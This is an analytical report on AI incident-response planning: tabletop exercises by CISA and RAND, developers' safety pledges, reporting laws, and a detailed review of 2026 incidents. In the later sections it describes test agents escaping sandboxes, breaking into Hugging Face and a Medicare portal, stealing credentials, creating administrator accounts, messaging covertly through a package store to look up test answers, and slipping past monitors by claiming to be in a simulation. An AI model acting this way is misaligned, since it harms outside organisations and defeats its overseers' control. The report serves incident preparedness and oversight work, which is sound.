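AI developers have promised exercises, and OpenAI states that it holds them, but no developer seems to have published an after-action report from one. An outside reviewer who asks a developer what its last exercise found will often get a private answer or none. The best-documented exercises come from a US government agency and the research organisation RAND, and most of them tested how governments would respond.

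### Two American exercises

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with industry, led the four-hour session at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system and discussed how their organisations would share information and cooperate.

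Four hours divided equally among so many people would have given each less than five minutes to speak, even without the opening and closing speeches. Participants may have learned whom to call at the FBI, but that isn't enough time to discover, for example, that a company's plan names no deputy for the head of training.

CISA named 13 companies that took part, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several security firms. OpenAI was the only one whose main business was training highly capable general-purpose models. CISA didn't name Google or Anthropic, but its list ended with "other leading technology firms". OpenAI's comment on the exercise came from its head of security, and most of the other companies' comments also came from security staff or security firms. Security staff are suited to an exercise about a break-in, but an exercise about a misbehaving model also needs the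 people who train the model.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for this exercise and a second exercise later that year. Three of them mention information sharing. The fourth was to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, which is the closest either exercise came to testing a developer's own procedures. CISA hasn't published what it learned about any company's procedures.

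The objectives are also much looser than the ones FEMA recommends. FEMA's fictional city fails its objective if it doesn't issue an alert within 15 minutes, whereas participants can't fail an objective to "explore" opportunities for sharing information. Loose objectives were probably reasonable for a first meeting. Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told CyberScoop that part of the work was to agree on vocabulary with companies that were new to the partnership. He said an AI incident could mean an attack that endangers the AI system itself or one that endangers another system the AI had created.

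At the time, CISA didn't release the details of the exercise's three modules. It has since posted scenarios from the series online, so a developer can download one and replace the invented AI system with its own.

The second exercise took place in September 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Companies that use AI in critical infrastructure joined this time, and the scenario concerned financial services. The participants tested a draft playbook for cooperation between companies and the government. This was more useful than open discussion, because people who try to follow a draft can point to the paragraph where they got stuck.

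#### The playbook that came out of them

CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook contains a checklist of what a company might report about an incident, such as how staff noticed it and which systems it affected. It also explains what CISA does with a report, who CISA may share it with, and which laws protect the company that sent it.

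Despite its name, the document has few steps for stopping an incident. An on-call engineer could learn from it whom to notify, but not whether to halt the run. It also covers only incidents that, without lawful authority, endanger an AI system, something the AI enables or creates, or the information stored on either. Theft of model weights clearly qualifies, but a paying customer getting a model to write out a pathogen design probably doesn't, for the same reason that the case fits badly into ordinary computer security.

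In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who took part in the exercise, praises how CISA ran it and wants more such exercises. But he argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. One group might contain a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and each would want different information and worry about different leaks. Lucas suggests asking what information each organisation lacks and how it would benefit from having it. He suspects that companies already have enough channels, and that they stay quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits.

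The finished checklist addresses part of this, since companies know which facts CISA would like, but it does little about the incentive. The organisers of a tabletop could test that incentive by asking each company's lawyer, at a particular point in the scenario, whether she would send the report now. If most refused, the organisers would know that a better form wouldn't help.

Lucas also doubts that AI incidents need their own arrangements. He sees AI as a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams will absorb into their existing procedures. That may be right for a bank whose chatbot leaks account details, but it is less convincing for the company that trains the model, because a bank's procedures don't cover whether to stop a training run.

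### The White House against rogue agents

RAND has been running a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task as well as a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that used the same scenario, "Robot Insurgency", with different participants each time.

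Each session was designed to last two hours, with no preparation and between 10 and 16 players. They took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked them what to recommend to the president. The scenario had two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
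2. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents acting outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

The players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response and a government couldn't easily pursue both at once. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation near Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

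Attribution mattered partly because the scenario withheld the culprit's name and then asked the players how to respond. More usefully, the players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These actions are the national equivalent of the first page in a symptom-based playbook, an idea the players reached independently of the nuclear industry.

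In every session, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or what the shutdown would do to the economy. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from abroad. Some players proposed physical off-switches, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network.

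Players in the sessions wanted a detailed response plan and believed the United States didn't have one. They also wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model, and many pointed out that most such people work for AI companies. But according to Smith and colleagues, the players were current and former officials, RAND analysts, and researchers from universities and think tanks. Nobody played the developer, so the exercise couldn't show how long a company would take to answer the government's questions, or whether it would know the answers.

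The players' backgrounds also make the sessions a limited guide to a real White House. Across the four groups, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. In one session, 11 of the 12 were analysts, nine of them junior. Junior analysts haven't had to choose between two departments that both claim to be in charge, though they may well reason better than a cabinet secretary about a cyberattack. RAND wanted varied audiences because the subject is so uncertain, which makes sense for collecting ideas. The fourth session, in which all 11 players had government experience, is the best evidence of how officials might behave.

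### Three European cabinets and FlowGPT

RAND used a similar two-turn format in Europe with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe organised the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

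The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model whose developer the government had funded and publicly supported. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers could at least put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competing model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights, so ministers could no longer solve the problem by persuading one company to restrict access.

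Shamir and colleagues report six issues that dominated all three sessions, although their list has seven entries. One of these, on using the crisis to push through lasting reforms, was more of an opportunity than a dispute. The other six were:

- when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis
- whether to act against a company that the government had promoted as a national champion
- how to manage a risk that nobody outside the company could measure
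- how to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download
- how to protect critical infrastructure, for example by restricting access to the model or by simulating attacks on vulnerable systems
- whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries

The first dispute arose because the European officials had no agreed threshold for a crisis. Like the staff of the fictional AI developer, who spent 34 of their 38 minutes on who could stop a run, they spent time on a question that could have been settled beforehand. Afterwards, they wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance.

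National agencies also didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-assisted attacks, so the officials in the exercise couldn't decide what to protect first.

Governments relied heavily on what the developer chose to tell them, because they had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. The scenario gave the players no reliable assessment, so they were bound to complain about not having one, and a government with a capable testing institute would be better off. But even a good institute would usually have tested the model before release, and wouldn't have the logs showing how criminals had recently used it.

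Developers can learn from the officials' questions what a government will ask for in the first hours. A company could test how quickly its staff can answer them, including how many accounts are involved, whether the company can block those accounts without blocking hospitals, and whether anyone has copied the weights. If the answers take two days, ministers will act on guesses in the meantime.

Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. For example, telling water companies which remote-access tool to switch off will do more good than telling the whole country to be vigilant.

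### Whose plan did they test?

| Exercise | Who played | What they tried out |
|---|---|---|
| JCDC, June 2024 | Technology companies and US agencies | How companies and government would share information |
| JCDC, September 2024 | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | A draft playbook for sharing information |
| RAND, "Robot Insurgency", 2025 | US officials and analysts | The US government's response |
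| RAND Europe, published 2026 | Senior German, Dutch and French officials | A national government's response |

Only the second JCDC exercise is known to have tested a particular document. In the RAND exercises, the players mostly found that they had no document to test. That is a good result for a government, and each session took only two hours, but it doesn't show a developer whether a particular clause of its own plan works.

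None of the published accounts describes an exercise in which a developer and a government respond at the same time, each with only the facts it would have in a real incident. Such an exercise could use two rooms. Engineers at the fictional company would argue about 41 uploads in one, while officials in the other decided whether to warn the banks. Organisers would measure how long a fact known in the first room took to reach the second, and record what happened to it on the way. Most of the problems in RAND's European sessions would probably appear as information passed between the rooms.

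### What the companies have promised

#### Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios and running exercises to make sure it was ready. The commitment remained in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic gave three examples of such scenarios: pausing training when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), including by restricting access to the model in an emergency.

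Anthropic's pledge set no frequency, didn't commit the company to publishing anything, and didn't mention a model that acts outside its instructions. Still, an outsider could ask whether the company had kept it.

The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, no longer includes that pledge. The governance section has eight commitments, including anonymous reporting channels for staff and regular briefings for the trust that helps oversee the company, but none mentions exercises or procedures for incidents. The pledge probably disappeared in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite.

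Anthropic may still be holding the exercises without the pledge. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and will deal with legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. But the policy also has an outside party review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. With the pledge gone, that reviewer no longer has a reason to ask when the last exercise took place.

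Anthropic could fix this without rewriting its policy again. Under the current policy, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also commits to keeping its safety measures as described in the reports, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. Anthropic could therefore restore most of the old pledge, and add the frequency it lacked, by including one sentence in a report stating that it rehearses its response to weight theft twice a year.

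#### OpenAI

OpenAI once had the most thoughtful promise of the three companies. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, provided for "safety drills" to help staff practise default responses to fast-moving emergencies. An internal advisory group would call for these drills at least once a year, as a recommended minimum. OpenAI also wanted to consider how the responses would hold up against the pressures of its business and its own culture. Few companies acknowledge in writing that such pressures, like the chief operating officer's wish to restart the run by Monday, can affect an emergency response.

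The second version, from April 2025, describes safeguards and security controls in more detail, including the handling of security incidents, but it appears to have dropped the drills.

In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told the news site Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The wording suggests tabletops rather than exercises in which people stop real jobs. OpenAI didn't say how many exercises it had held, what the scenarios were, who took part or whether anything changed afterwards, so the statement is only evidence that exercises happen.

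#### Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, has used the phrase "response plan" for a plan that sets out which safeguards the company will add when tests show a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. This is closer to a release decision than to emergency response, so the phrase could mislead readers. The 2024 and 2025 editions don't seem to contain a pledge to hold exercises.

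Google as a whole, however, has rehearsed failures since 2006, when it began its Disaster Recovery Testing programme. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). Over several days each year, staff simulate disasters, such as an earthquake that cuts off the headquarters, and cause real failures in working systems to see what breaks.

The programme's early drills exposed problems similar to the invented company's trouble with its conference number. In one drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right phone line. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could take only 40. During a later call, somebody put the line on hold and everyone else heard hold music. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed at least the second and third faults, because a facilitator would simply have said that everyone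 was on the call.

These drills covered outages, which are a different problem from a model that misbehaves while every server runs normally. But Google is already used to interrupting real systems on purpose, which is the hardest part of a functional exercise to introduce. Adding a scenario about an AI agent would be a much smaller step for Google than for a company that has never done this.

#### Ratings by outsiders

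The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The institute has looked at many things, including emergency drills and escalation procedures.

The overall grade is a poor guide to either. It combines dozens of indicators, from published research to whistleblower protection, so a company could improve its grade without testing its incident response. The institute relies on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company that holds excellent exercises in secret may score worse than one that describes mediocre ones. A date and a count of the serious findings still open would be more useful for this purpose than a grade. A company should also publish both after an outside review.

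### Rehearsing the political aftermath

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "the day after"* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. The scenarios involve AI disrupting financial services, communications, or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* adds that the cause might be agents that escape from a test environment or a criminal who misuses a publicly available model. Several unnamed industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

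Much of this planning is about politics. The executives expect public anger and attempts in Congress to slow or stop AI development. They want to brief members of Congress beforehand to influence whatever laws follow. OpenAI added to its statement that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Axios report relies largely on anonymous sources, and it doesn't cover whether the same companies put as much effort into rehearsing containment. OpenAI's statement might refer to quite different exercises from those Axios describes. Planning for political trouble isn't scandalous in itself, since companies in other industries do it too.

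But an exercise that begins the day after an incident can't find faults in what the company does during it. Containment has already failed when the scenario opens, and the players are discussing how to explain the failure. They will practise what to tell a senator about the shutdown command without learning whether the command works. The planning also risks producing what Lee Clarke describes, a plan whose main purpose is to persuade outsiders that somebody is in control.

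Planners could turn the same idea into a good test. Near the end of an ordinary tabletop, the facilitator could hand the players a letter in which a congressional committee asks when someone first noticed the incident, who had the authority to stop the model and when they used it, and what evidence shows that the model has stopped. Players would have to answer from the records they kept during the exercise. The fictional company would have done badly on the last question because its staff deleted the session records at minute 65.

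### What the law requires

Several governments now require AI developers to describe how they would respond to an incident and to report serious ones. The main American and European rules don't clearly require a developer to rehearse.

| Rule | Main deadline for a report | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
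| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Not required |
| EU, Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No explicit duty for incident response |
| China, cybersecurity rules | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Required for critical infrastructure |

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to describe their incident response in a published safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

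The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. Weight theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California law would therefore probably not require the fictional company to report its Saturday incident. An agent reached the internet, published a working password and went largely unmonitored for two weeks, but nobody was injured and the agent hadn't clearly deceived anyone. A company that set its internal triggers to match the law would miss most of the incidents it could learn from.

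New York amended its RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, to resemble California's law, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. That period begins when the developer learns of an incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. People can argue for a long time over when that was, so an exercise should make them discuss it by having the lawyer ask for the exact minute to put on the form.

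Developers could also use SB 53 to make a promise to run exercises binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own published framework. A commitment in that framework to twice-yearly exercises would therefore be legally enforceable, unlike one in a voluntary policy, although a company's lawyers may prefer to leave it out for that reason.

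#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The Code's deadline for a developer's first report depends on the kind of harm its model was involved in. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

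This schedule fits the way incidents develop better than a single deadline does, because a company can report early and correct its report later. Unlike California's law, the Code also treats the theft of weights as serious before anybody has been hurt. But staff have to classify the harm to know which deadline applies, and on the second day they may not know whether it is a breach or a disruption. The safest rule for a playbook is to work to the shortest deadline that might apply.

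The Code does call for security teams that can handle incidents, and for tests in which experts attack a company's defences. Those tests can show whether an intruder could get in, but they don't necessarily involve the executives, lawyers and press officers who would have to decide what to do next.

#### China

Chinese rules come closest to requiring exercises. The Cybersecurity Law requires all network operators to have emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents, and operators of critical information infrastructure must also rehearse theirs regularly. The authorities decide which systems count as critical and don't publish a full list, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any AI developer must hold such rehearsals.

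Reporting deadlines are also much shorter. Since November 2025, most companies have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. A company can't meet a one-hour deadline if it is drafting its first report during the incident, so the short deadline may encourage companies to rehearse even where no rule requires it. It may also lead them to file reports that contain very little information.

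These rules concern damage to networks and data, so a model that gives a customer dangerous instructions might not trigger them. In 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a more relevant guide, on emergency response for generative AI services, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

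## What did the incidents of 2026 show about response plans?

AI developers publish very little about their exercises, so the best public evidence of how they respond comes from real incidents. Several times in 2026, a model that a developer was testing or training broke into someone else's systems. These incidents tested response plans harder than a tabletop exercise would, because staff had no warning and no facilitator.

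### Four cases

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got online through flaws in a shared store of software packages and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems during tests built by a contractor, Irregular, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

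Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's four incidents | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, reviewing old records | Anthropic, reviewing old records | OpenAI |
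| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | One in January, the others from April | 20 September |
| Developer detected it | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | From 23 July; the January case in August | By 25 September |
| Containment | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July | None during the breach | None by staff during the tests | OpenAI stopped the run |
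| Affected organisation told | 20 July | 10 September | By September | Unclear |
| Made public | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Late September | 30 July; the January case in September | By 25 September |
| Event to detection | 8 days | Up to 54 days | About 3 months for the April case, 7 for January | At most 5 days |
| Detection to notification | 1 day | At least 29 days | Unclear | Unclear |
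| Notification to developer's publication | 1 day | About two weeks | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after deliberately giving a model internet access for a test. Models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems in evaluations involving Irregular, though neither company seems to have published as detailed a timeline. In October, the AI company Cohere said that a model from Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test.

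California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

### Detection

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face:

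- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package store as a message board, and saw agents getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights.

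The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems two weeks after the June alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some warning signs and failing to act on others. In June, the alarm went off and the investigators understood what it showed, so a better detector wouldn't have helped much.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in use. In September the company began rolling out a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The process could help the next team that notices something odd, provided someone with the power to act reads the reports.

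OpenAI believes its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done. And staff might have dismissed this alarm, as they did the one in June.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the most serious case, in which the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. This is another reason to trust network records over a model's own account.

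Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI's public disclosure two days earlier, according to the office of US Representative Casar, which has been questioning the company. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic conceded in its August post that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations, which supports the office's argument.

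On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It took OpenAI three more days to connect the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package store, but OpenAI learned this only when the two companies compared notes on 20 July. A playbook could include the simple step of searching the developer's own network records for contact with the victim whenever anyone reports an attack by unidentified agents.

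### Authority to stop

After the 27 June alarm, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. They seem to have lacked a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is worrying but incomplete. Nothing in the company's report suggests that they lacked permission to stop the test, unlike the fictional engineer who had to find the head of training.

OpenAI's monitoring system should now notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and they no longer need to prove danger first.

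The events of 19 July show how much this might help. All the times come from OpenAI's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of one of the underlying machines |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store |
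| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The response took five hours and 34 minutes. Under the new time limits, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents stole the credentials. But the alarm came from a security tool rather than the system that reads models' reasoning, and responders couldn't have paused the right tests until they worked out, later, which ones had caused it. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt tests across the company by type, agent or task, and another to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

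The June alarm shows a weakness in the new rule. During their first investigation, responders found that the odd traffic came from one of OpenAI's own tests, but nobody had authorised the agents' message board. Under pressure, staff could easily treat an alarm as false once they have an explanation for it. The rule should therefore require staff to check whether anyone had authorised what the agents were doing.

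### Containment

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This is an example of the symptom-based approach. The company cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to the timeline relayed by Dubach on a personal website. By then the agents had been running commands on its live systems for about two days, so the response was useful but not especially fast.

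In its first containment, on 5 July, OpenAI treated the incident as a compromised piece of software. Responders took the package store offline, preserved its records and revoked the agents' credentials. This was better than the response of the fictional company, which deleted its evidence, but it closed only the route the agents had used and left them free to look for another.

The later containment was much broader and took ten days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and those derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that staff had missed from the same family.

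Searching an inventory of running model copies would have been faster than searching all of the company's computing systems. A developer can test its inventory by asking someone to list every running version of a model within an hour.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first group would not have prevented this, so responders also need to remove whatever a misbehaving agent has written.

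Each test in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so staff watching in real time could have intervened. In one case, the model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. This was probably luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the test from points partway through. In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Giving every agent a working way to stop and report a problem takes little effort and might have prevented that incident.

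### Finding everyone affected

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a group of tests that also had access. Staff found these in August while collecting files for METR's investigation, and the January incident was among them. The search depended on knowing which tests had internet access, and a mistaken belief about which tests had it was what had caused the incidents.

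The second search did not rely on the list. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The wide search was clearly better, but the narrow one let Anthropic publish its first three cases within a week. A response plan can require both searches, and require the early announcement to mention that the wider one is under way.

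OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the review was covering about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

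Most of this work would be easier if the company had kept a searchable record of every outside address its agents contacted. Kwon agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told it. When a developer can't rely on victims to notice a breach, tracing them is one of its most important jobs.

### Telling those affected

OpenAI notified some organisations quickly. It reported the flaw in the package store to the store's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, a day after finding the compromise. It contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the company's credentials among the agents' files. Reporting a software flaw to its maker is routine in computer security, and Hugging Face was already expecting news about an attack.

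The Medicare notification had neither advantage, and it went badly:

1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.
2. At 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used.
3. At 2:12 p.m. the next day, the agency's staff saw it during a daily check of the inbox.
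4. On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability.
5. Nine days after the email, the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He told the inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it would now use all the right channels. OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and then update them regularly.

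Those corrections address the right problem. Knowing that its portal had a security hole mattered much more to Services Australia than the facts OpenAI was waiting for. A short message prepared in advance would have been enough if it had gone to a person. A developer with no contact at an agency can call the country's cybersecurity centre and ask for one.

Part of the delay occurred at the agency, where an email about a foreign company's AI entering a government system sat for almost 36 hours in the queue for ordinary tips. The sender can't control how another organisation handles its email, but its response plan can require staff to keep trying until somebody confirms that they have read the message. The tabled documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The two sides could have settled this by agreeing on a publication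 time in their first call.

Early announcements will contain mistakes. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed.

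OpenAI also revised its account, including by adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are healthy as long as the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. If revisions were held against companies, they would have a good reason to delay disclosure until they were certain, which is what went wrong in Australia. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

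### Deciding to resume

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July may have been its most damaging. Responders had found the flaw behind the takeover of the package store, rebuilt the store and blocked the vulnerable routes. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, which would have suggested that the repair worked. But agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

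This restart would probably have satisfied the fictional company's new rule, which requires staff to find the cause, fix it and check the fix before restarting. That rule isn't strict enough. OpenAI had dealt with how the agents got out, but not with why they kept trying. It later reported that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time looked for other ways to get the answer. The rule should also require staff to explain why the agents won't look for another exit, or why a second escape would do no harm.

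#### The pauses

Both companies later paused much more than one test. These pauses were large-scale containment measures, so they also needed a trigger, a scope and a condition for resuming.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face attack | The hacking test, then all training and use of the main model involved | Case by case, with restricted networks, monitoring and review |
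| OpenAI, August | Concerns following the attack | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | The largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Its own incidents and the one at the UK institute | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and riskier training for several weeks | Once new safeguards were running; some training tasks also needed manual review |
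| OpenAI, September | The 20 September escape, or earlier probing of US government sites | Training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on models OpenAI was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date for the largest run. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause.

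Press accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India links it to the escape on 20 September, and the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), to incidents in the summer. The pause came late if it was a response to the summer incidents. If it was a response to the escape, OpenAI acted within five days on a fairly small breach, which would be a big change from June.

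Anthropic's conditions for resuming are the easiest to check because an outsider could verify each of them, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can verify whether that company is "confident". Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment has no internet access. Testers must also confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent might try to leave a test it can't solve.

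Anthropic had used a stricter kind of restart before it knew about any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month after finding too many faulty ones. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks, and each flagged task had to be fixed and recertified before returning to a training run. Some reviewers still dismissed correct warnings as false positives, the same kind of mistake that OpenAI's responders made in June.

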